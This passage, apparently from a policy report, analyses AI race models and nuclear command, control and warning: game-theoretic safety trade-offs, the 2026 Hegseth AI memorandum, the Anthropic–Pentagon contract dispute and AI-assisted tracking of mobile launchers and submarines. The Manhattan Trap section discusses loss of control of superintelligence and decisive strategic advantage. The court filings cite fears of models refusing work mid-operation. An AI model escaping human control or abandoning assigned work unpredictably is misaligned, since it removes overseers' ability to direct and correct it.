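A team that knows nothing about either team's capabilities has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Cutting safety slightly would change the winner only if the two teams happened to be almost level, but it would add danger every time the team was going to win anyway. With these numbers the cut isn't worth making, so both teams take full precautions. Once capabilities are public, teams that are level know it and cut safety drastically. Teams that are far apart have little reason to cut safety, but they were already taking full precautions, so the overall danger rises. If μ were smaller, even teams without this information would cut safety.

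When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which expect to lose unless they take risks. A weak team can win only if every other team is also weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. This is why private knowledge is the safer of the two informed cases in the second row but not in the first.

The model's safest column requires a defence ministry not to know how good its own systems are, so it does not show that military secrecy in general is good for safety. The other two columns are more realistic, and which of them is safer depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. The model also assumes that teams are right on average about their rivals, whereas governments can be wrong. Trager (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability,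 while one that learns it is far behind may give up and so lower the risk. In that paper's model, public information is less risky than private information except in races where a tiny lead is usually enough to win. The deliberate ambiguity of the arms-race world, where governments know their own level of automation and hide it, is therefore probably a poor choice for safety.

### Safer technology and frustrated laggards

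Armstrong's teams each make a single choice, whereas real governments can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that can do both. Each state advances at random through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In every period it can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2, a weaker one that it understands better. The most powerful version has the best chance of winning the race and the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides. At level 3 the technology is completely safe, so a state benefits from waiting if nobody ends the race first. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

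Surprisingly, making the technology safer can lead states to deploy it sooner. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, the states can settle on not deploying it until they have fully mastered it. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 per cent, they deploy it only when neither is ahead. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it straight away.

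The draft's parameters imply that the chance of the whole race ending in disaster is about 4 per cent just above the upper threshold. If engineers then reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent, the total rises to about 17 per cent, because everyone now uses the safer product. Further improvements do reduce the total, since somebody deploys at once and the total is roughly the risk of that one deployment. But the product would have to become several times safer before the total fell back to 4 per cent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the states find the least dangerous equilibrium available to them.

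Safety improvements can lead states to take more risks, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, but partial progress on safety could persuade them that the weapons are good enough while substantial risks remain. The same could happen to a government in the human-controlled world that has kept AI out of targeting because it doesn't trust it. Safety research is most likely to backfire where states are holding back in this way. In the arms-race world the effect mostly disappears, because states there already deploy the riskiest systems and any improvement is a gain.

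The distance between rivals also matters, and close races are often the more dangerous ones. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if enmity is moderate or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A tie is then more dangerous because both states might deploy. But if enmity is high and the trailing state's technology is fairly effective, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The trailing state deploys immediately, at the limit of what it understands, because that is its best chance of winning. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the trailing state caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and both states could be more cautious.

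Which of these situations arises depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the less advanced technology. Under the conditions the draft sets out, nobody deploys early if this product is at most twice the risk of the cautious version. For a middle range of values, a tie is riskier than a gap, and above that range a gap is riskier. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, summarises the finding as the particular danger of closely matched competitors, which describes only the middle range. The higher range resembles Asymmetric Instability, where North Korea and Pakistan rush brittle systems into service while stronger states wait.

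In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, by contrast, a bigger lead never reduces safety. The models differ largely because of timing. In Armstrong's, the second team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. In the later model, the laggard can act while a cautious leader is still waiting. Nuclear forces are probably closer to the later model, since a state doesn't have to be first in AI to connect a bad system to its early-warning radars.

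Enmity is the only factor whose effect never reverses, since more of it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and his co-authors are therefore wary of advising third countries to help one side catch up or pull ahead, and think reducing hostility may work better. A companion draft, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), examines a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the two is a certain size, so even a well-designed bargain may be available only at certain times.

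### How well the models fit nuclear forces

Both models describe a race with a finishing line, which competition between strategic forces lacks. A state that fields a better warning system this year gains no permanent advantage, because its rival can field one next year. Coming second therefore does a state less harm than it does in the models, which weakens the case for cutting corners. Stafford and his co-authors acknowledge that the finishing line matters a great deal, and expect that in a race that ends only when one side gives up, most of the corner-cutting would happen around the point where the laggard is about to drop out. Routine improvements in NC3 don't end the race, though a technology that could find every submarine might effectively do so.

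The lack of a finishing line also increases the danger in one respect. The winner in Armstrong's model risks disaster once, whereas a state with an unreliable warning system risks it every day the system is on. If the chance of a catastrophic false alarm were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one over twenty years would be about 18 per cent. A government that compares this year's advantage with this year's risk will leave out most of the long-term risk.

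An unreliable system can also harm its owner before it harms a rival. The payoff table at the start can include this risk by subtracting a fixed cost whenever a state deploys, whatever its rival does. With a cost of 0.5, deploying alone is worth 4.5 and joint deployment 0.5, so both states still deploy. With a cost of 2.5, deploying alone is worth less than joint restraint, and joint deployment is worth less than restraint alone, so neither deploys. With a cost of 1.5, deploying alone is worth 3.5 and joint deployment −0.5, so each state wants to deploy if the other holds back and to hold back if the other deploys. The two equilibria have one state racing and the other waiting, which is close to Asymmetric Instability. In that game, the waiting state holds back because its rival is carrying the risk, not because it is naive or weak.

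The risk of harming itself does not always make a state cautious. When the US military moved quickly to new kinds of aircraft during the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, and it kept flying them. Stafford and his co-authors, who cite this case, also solved a version of their model in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Both of their main results still hold in that version, but states no longer have a motive to deploy early to pre-empt a rival's accident. A false nuclear alarm fits neither version neatly, because the owner might launch at a country that had done nothing and then suffer the retaliation.

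All of these calculations also assume that governments know the risk. In practice they would estimate it from tests and simulations, and their estimates would differ. If several states judge the same immature technology, the most optimistic one deploys it first, even if the average judgement is sound. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A race can therefore start by mistake, without any state knowingly accepting the risk.

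The most serious mismatch may be the formula c − s, in which every gain in safety reduces competitiveness. For a commander, a tool that fails unpredictably is a worse weapon, and the wary NC3 operators whom Reiner described seem to agree. Where reliability helps win wars, competition should lead to more testing.

This applies only to the "always" half of the always/never rule. Competition gives a military good reason to make sure that its weapons work when ordered, but much less reason to add locks and confirmations that delay their use. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they lost contact with Washington, though he knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". He made the same trade-off that the models describe, and it did not involve the weapons' reliability. For AI, the equivalent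 would be a targeting tool that passes every accuracy test but leaves an officer only thirty seconds to object.

### The Manhattan Trap

So far the prize has been a moderate advantage, but some Americans argue for racing because they expect a much larger one from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race defeats itself. They start from the racers' own premises, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that governments are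 rational, want to survive and understand the stakes.

The first consequence of racing is a danger of war. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the racing state's data centres before that state finishes building superintelligence, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or worse. The racing state could avoid this in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing and there is no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, which is hard because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might hold off because they think they can win, which requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety.

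Winning that race brings two further problems. Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would give engineers the least time to learn to control the system. If they did control it, whoever held it could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both superpowers would prefer joint restraint even to being the only one to race, which makes the game a stag hunt.

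The argument from there to "cooperation is achievable" is weaker. The illustrative payoff table gives each state 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. Read in the usual order, it also gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to its racing rival. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the other state did, which contradicts the accompanying text, so the two entries were presumably swapped. With them corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, which is a very low threshold.

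But another example in the same paper sets a much higher threshold for holding back. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Katzke and Futerman count Chinese dominance as being as bad as loss of control, so the United States builds. On those assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. For the required confidence to fall to 11 per cent, the combined danger of war, loss of control and dictatorship from racing would have to be about 89 per cent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers are extreme, but they give no estimate and explicitly take no position on how likely loss of control is.

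They also say that the trust required falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. That isn't always so, because the trust required also depends on the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff is −20 instead of 0, the gap stays the same but the trust required rises from 11 to 72 per cent. Someone who thinks that being second means subjugation will therefore not be convinced that little trust is needed.

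The most common argument against restraint is that it hands the lead to a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, documents how often officials and companies use it. OpenAI, for example, told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri answers that leads are too short to justify giving up safety rules, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is a good point, but those figures measure test performance. Fielding military systems also takes years of procurement and training, so a state that falls behind there may stay behind for some time.

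Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a stronger reply in 2024, arguing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A state that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make the system safe. Armstrong's formula supports this. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety and a lead of 0.1 gives almost none. However, the state has to keep its lead long enough to use it. In a study included in Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with security as good as that project's, rival AI teams would stay close behind. A large lead would also give a hostile rival the most reason to gamble or attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US administration would use its lead for safety at all, given how little concern it has shown for the problem.

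They are also less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They still think a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's systems improving themselves very quickly. Superintelligence also might not give the winner a decisive advantage. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, states would lose their main reason to race, and there would be much less reason to expect the war that Katzke and Futerman predict.

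Nobody has settled whether this competition is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, seem to favour the less hopeful of the two, judging by the title of their 2025 paper, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing at all, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. That worry is reasonable in a stag hunt, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both states would race whatever they believed.

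The Manhattan Trap applies only partly to nuclear command systems. The IST workshop deliberately left out superintelligence, and no warning classifier would give its owner the power to disarm a rival overnight. A government that refused such a classifier would lose far less than one that refused superintelligence, so it should need less trust in its rivals. But it would also have much less to base that trust on. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification for superintelligence because huge data centres are visible from space and distinct from most civilian AI. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses look nearly the same. A software update in an existing command bunker would be even harder to detect.

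## Competitive pressure in actual military programmes

Race models assume that governments give up some safety for speed when they fear a rival. The clearest public sign of this is a memorandum of 9 January 2026, in which Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, set out an AI strategy for the whole military. He ordered the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). But nearly all evidence of this kind concerns conventional forces and office work. Evidence that any state is racing to put AI into its nuclear command system is much harder to find.

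### Speed and testing in the American strategy

Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Armstrong's teams make the same choice when they cut safety to keep up, but they know what they are giving up. Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk or say how imperfect alignment would have to be before it became unacceptable.

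Hegseth may not have meant AI safety by "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, but elsewhere in the memorandum he twice uses "align" in its ordinary office sense, about policies that agree with one another. He may only have been telling officials not to wait for everyone's consent.

His treatment of testing is a better guide. He orders the elimination of "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification" and contracting, among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which seems to put testing among the obstacles, though the order could also mean removing whatever slows testers down. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war.

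The same pressure affects the rules for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, required them to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Hegseth doesn't mention the directive, but he tells officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum. Because the directive is an internal policy and not a law, the board could presumably waive parts of it.

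Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Test results for one version of a model are only a partial guide to the next, so testers would have about a month to repeat their work before the forces began using the replacement. That may be a reasonable risk for software that drafts routine paperwork. His principle that "failure accelerates learning" also suits such software, because its failures are frequent and do little harm, but it doesn't suit missile warning, where there are no real attacks to learn from and one false alarm at the wrong moment could start a war.

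In Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, a critic complains that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", and a tool that doesn't work should score badly on them. But such measures capture average usefulness, so a warning tool that helped its operators every day and failed disastrously once in ten years would have excellent scores for most of the decade.

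So the memorandum supports the models' assumption about corner-cutting fairly well. It is weaker evidence that rivals are the cause. Hegseth refers to adversaries in general, but he names neither China nor Russia nor any foreign programme, and he describes the race as "fueled by" commercial innovation in the American private sector. A department that wanted to keep up with what American companies sell might hurry even without a foreign competitor. (He does mention classified annexes, which may contain the intelligence about rivals.)

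Hegseth also believes that the United States is already ahead, and Aschenbrenner expected a state in that position to use some of its lead to improve safety. Hegseth wants to "build on" the lead and sets none of it aside for assurance. This is one memorandum from one government, but it is consistent with the doubts Rendall and his co-authors have about this administration.

The memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Of its seven showcase projects, Agent Network is the closest to the concerns of the IST exercise. It would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, would move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", but the description is too vague to show whether this includes nuclear deterrence. Hegseth's orders do, however, apply to STRATCOM, a combatant command whose six responsibilities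 include nuclear operations and NC3, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Each combatant command had 30 days to choose at least three projects to follow the showcase ones and to appoint an officer in charge of AI integration. STRATCOM could satisfy the order with logistics software, but the memorandum neither exempts NC3 nor sets a higher standard of testing for it.

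### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth gave the department 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. It was already arguing over similar wording with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

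In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In a public statement Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. It had offered to help make the technology more reliable and said that the department had not taken up the offer.

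Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses of its products within three days. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes that label as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's services, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth's department issued the designation in March.

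The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed more about authority than about weapons. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was its settled view, Anthropic's limit prohibited something the department had no plans to do. The department still had a serious argument, which is that an elected government answers for how its forces fight and a commander can't plan around a supplier's terms of service. Amodei conceded that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. But a contract was also one of the few limits on use that officials could not waive by themselves.

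Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have split over them. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the laws define supply chain risk differently.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
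| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position on 20 November 2026 | Permanent injunction against it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with the company straight after blacklisting it. The appeals court in Washington found no retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply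 chain risk’ designation* reports that the same court had earlier declined to suspend the designation, citing an "active military conflict".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. To justify this, he said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the San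 Francisco court's undisputed facts.

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is the most relevant part of the affair for a study of races. A company that holds back alone loses the sale to one that doesn't, much as the state that holds back alone does worst in a prisoner's dilemma. The department had plenty of alternatives. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions its plan to run Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, a penalty on top of the usual cost of losing a customer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could be used against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Suppliers who read it that way have a reason not to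 propose restrictions. This pressure comes from a customer and would exist even if no foreign rival were racing.

Both sides also said they were worried about reliability. The department feared that a model might refuse to work in the middle of an operation, while Anthropic feared that one might kill the wrong people. These concerns correspond closely to the "always" and "never" halves of the rule for nuclear weapons.

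Neither of Anthropic's two limits mentions nuclear command, and nothing in the dispute shows that the department wanted Claude for it. The dispute is indirectly relevant because a contract that permits any lawful use also permits nuclear uses unless a law prohibits them. The new wording therefore removes the supplier as a possible check on those uses.

### What Strategic Command has said

STRATCOM's leaders want more AI and argue for it in competitive terms. *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) quotes General Cotton, the former commander, as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Because an advantage is relative to a rival, this gives STRATCOM a reason to move at least as fast as its rivals. Cotton also insisted on "a human decision in the loop".

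Considering conventional and nuclear adoption separately helps in weighing the evidence, but one of Cotton's hopes was that superiority in AI would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". If the two kinds of force share planning tools and data, software that a conventional headquarters adopted under the 30-day rule could supply information to nuclear planners, who would have tested it far more slowly or not bought it at all. Shanahan's example of a machine-written summary that ends up in a nuclear assessment is a small case of this.

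His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium that the country was going through a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's simultaneous projects. That leaves open whether the AI is meant for NC3, but the timing makes it likely that someone will propose using it there, since an agency replacing a warning system has to decide what goes into the new one. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also thinks that the modernisation makes the question of AI more pressing.

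The evidence of caution is better for the weapons themselves. The B-21 bomber will carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the United States decided against developing it as an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly because of the nuclear mission. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, cites the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The example is fairly clear because Rand gave the nuclear mission as a reason for keeping a crew. But it is ten years old, and removing a pilot is much more visible than removing an analyst who reads the raw reports.

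Reiner's account of wary operators and slow procurement supports the same conclusion. Slow procurement gave the operators time to object, though it was never intended as a safety measure. Hegseth's board exists to shorten that time. Operators would still distrust the tools, but it is hard to predict whether their distrust could withstand monthly reports on the speed of adoption.

### Russia, China and the smaller nuclear states

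President Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle to carry "massive nuclear ordnance". The weapon, now called Poseidon, is closer to a torpedo than a submarine and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether it exists and how near it is to deployment. A leader who wants to deter or impress has reason to announce a weapon early, so Putin's speech is better evidence of what Russia wants others to believe than of what it has.

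Other Russian sources have discussed nuclear-armed uncrewed bombers, but speculation by specialists doesn't show that the government has adopted the idea. Outsiders have pieced together most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system, and they still dispute how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. With so much uncertain about a Cold War system, confident claims about AI in Russian command posts today need unusually good evidence. Poseidon delivers a weapon and Perimeter transmits orders, so neither is evidence of whether Russia uses machine learning to interpret warnings.

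Even less is public about China. The most relevant official position is the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover warning or planning software. Saltini and colleagues infer that China's simpler command system would make new technology easier to adopt, but this doesn't show whether China intends to adopt it. Technical papers can't show what either country's forces use, since a missile classifier may work well on a laboratory's data without any warning centre using it.

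Shanahan reported a lack of evidence for India, Pakistan and North Korea in 2025, and that still seems the right starting point for these countries. In the IST scenario, Pakistan and North Korea rush AI into early warning, but this is an assumption.

This matters for judging American claims about a race, because a government that can't see into its rivals' command systems can easily imagine that they are ahead, and secrecy makes that fear hard to disprove. Hegseth's memorandum could have a similar effect abroad. Foreign planners will read that the American military has decided to accept more risk in return for speed, and nothing in the memorandum excludes nuclear forces.

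### Arms race or adoption competition

Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace. The defence analyst Paul Scharre prefers to call it an adoption competition. The distinction matters because much military AI is commercial software that exists anyway, and militaries are competing to put it to use first.

The sums involved give Scharre's term some support. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and the Army's contract with Salesforce for AI-enabled systems, which Inkstick puts at $5.6 billion over ten years, averages $560 million. Together they make up less than a tenth of 1 per cent of an American defence budget of well over $800 billion. These contracts are only part of AI spending, and Hegseth promises "substantial resources" for computing power. But spending is a poor measure of the danger. A faulty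 classifier in a warning centre might cost less than a single aircraft, and the race models depend only on a trade-off between safety and speed, not on large budgets. An adoption competition can produce the same corner-cutting as an arms race, possibly with fewer visible signs.

Horowitz's stronger objection is that militaries have good reasons to avoid unreliable AI whatever their rivals do, because they want systems that work and a system with large safety flaws doesn't. He anticipates the reply that armed forces already live with known cyber vulnerabilities, and answers that a vulnerable network still works until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm with inadequate training data can fail without any enemy action. Militaries also test strictly, and he says the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to American forces adopting it. Finally, leaders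 dislike limiting their own options in a nuclear crisis, so they have little reason to let a machine control escalation.

These arguments aren't equally secure. The testing argument depends on rules that Hegseth has told officials to speed up or remove, so those rules protect the United States less than they used to. The argument about leaders is stronger because it rests on their interest in keeping power over the decision, which a procurement board can't waive. But it applies mainly to launch authority, and a president who would never let software order a strike may still accept software that sorts intelligence reports.

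Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first, which he calls a hype period, and sometimes to underrate it after it has improved, which he calls a trust gap. He doesn't claim that caution will always win. Michael's complaint that the department has historically deployed too little AI implies that it is in a trust gap, while Anthropic's refusal implies that it is in a hype period for autonomous weapons. Michael and Anthropic could both be right about different uses. Finding out requires testing the particular system for the particular job, and the 30-day rule may not allow enough time for that.

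Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. This implies that the United States, with submarines at sea and a large arsenal, will be careful. The absence of nuclear projects from Hegseth's memorandum is consistent with that, but also with such projects being classified. If the theory is right, the states that most need watching are those with small or vulnerable arsenals, and the least public information is available about them. Horowitz says that evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is "nascent" at best, which applies to his own reassurance as much as to the warnings he criticises.

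Caution inside nuclear organisations would not be enough by itself. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They could respond by preparing to launch on warning or by giving commanders advance authority to fire, without installing any AI in NC3.

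## How AI in warning and targeting changes the incentive to strike first

A government in a nuclear crisis might strike first because it thinks it can destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons, or because it fears losing its own if it waits. AI can strengthen both motives even if neither side gives software any part in launch decisions. It can expose weapons that were safe only because they were hidden, and it can change how much leaders trust an alarm and how long they have to think about it. Much of the same technology also helps states hide their forces and check their warnings, so the overall effect isn't obvious.

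### Tracking launchers and submarines

Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive by moving. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors collect far more data about them than analysts can review. Machine learning can scan images for vehicles that look like launchers, match the sightings with radio signals, and use past movements to suggest where to look next. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technological advances were already making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. They wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons, which would give its rivals good reason to build larger or better hidden forces.

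Improving tracking matters most when tracking is already good. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. The values of p below are invented.

| | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that none survives | 0.003% | 37% |
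| Chance that three or fewer survive | 0.8% | 98% |

If an attacker has a 0.90 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, a perfect first strike is practically impossible. At 0.99, a reckless leader might consider one, but there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives. Its missile could destroy a city, so fear of retaliation may well still prevent the attack. Better tracking probably changes the defender's incentives more than the attacker's. A state that expects one launcher to survive instead of ten, and can't be sure even of that one, has reason to disperse its launchers early, prepare to launch on warning or build more launchers. If Horowitz is right that states confident in their ability to retaliate will be careful with AI, better tracking would also make the states being tracked less careful with it.

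If each warhead works 95 per cent of the time, even perfect tracking can't raise p above 0.95 unless the attacker aims two warheads at each launcher. Missile defence makes up for poor tracking. If ten launchers survive with one missile each and a defence stops each missile with a probability of 0.9, one missile gets through on average, just as if p had been 0.99 with no defence. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make both surveillance and missile defence practical on a large scale, so that an attacker could tolerate an imperfect strike. This is a forecast, and no existing system comes close to it.

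The assumption of independence also matters a lot. Suppose instead that the tracking software has a 90 per cent chance of finding all 100 launchers and otherwise finds none. The average number of survivors is still ten, but there is now a 90 per cent chance that none survives and a 10 per cent chance that all do. Real systems would fall between these two cases. A single classifier used on every image will tend to make the same mistake about every launcher under the same camouflage, so an attacker who relies on it is taking an all-or-nothing gamble. That should discourage an attacker who understands the software, but it doesn't much reassure a defender who can't tell whether the camouflage works.

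### Physical limits and countermeasures

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine how well sensors could find the targets of a disarming strike. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both about 30 per cent of the time on average. An attacker would need to see all the targets at once, which is much harder. Using weather records for 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible together for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

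Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, but they used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 would cost $66–95 billion over 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the larger satellites would have covered, so the cost per square kilometre has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. But large numbers of satellites allow more frequent passes, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small ones could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

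Submarines are harder to find. One moving fast near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite radar might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine leaves no detectable surface wave. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports the argument that networks of uncrewed boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles could find submarines by other means. But *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two analysts, points out that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment in a vast and noisy ocean.

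Even with persistent surveillance of roads, an attacker would need AI to tell a launcher from a lorry. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile hidden in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated truck, one of hundreds of thousands on its roads. Generative AI could also help a state hide its missiles by producing fake radio traffic, and Fetter and Sankaran think that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. States may also hold back some of their tricks in peacetime. These would then be new to the attacker's software when they were used in a war, and the run-up to a nuclear war would probably be too short for the software to adapt.

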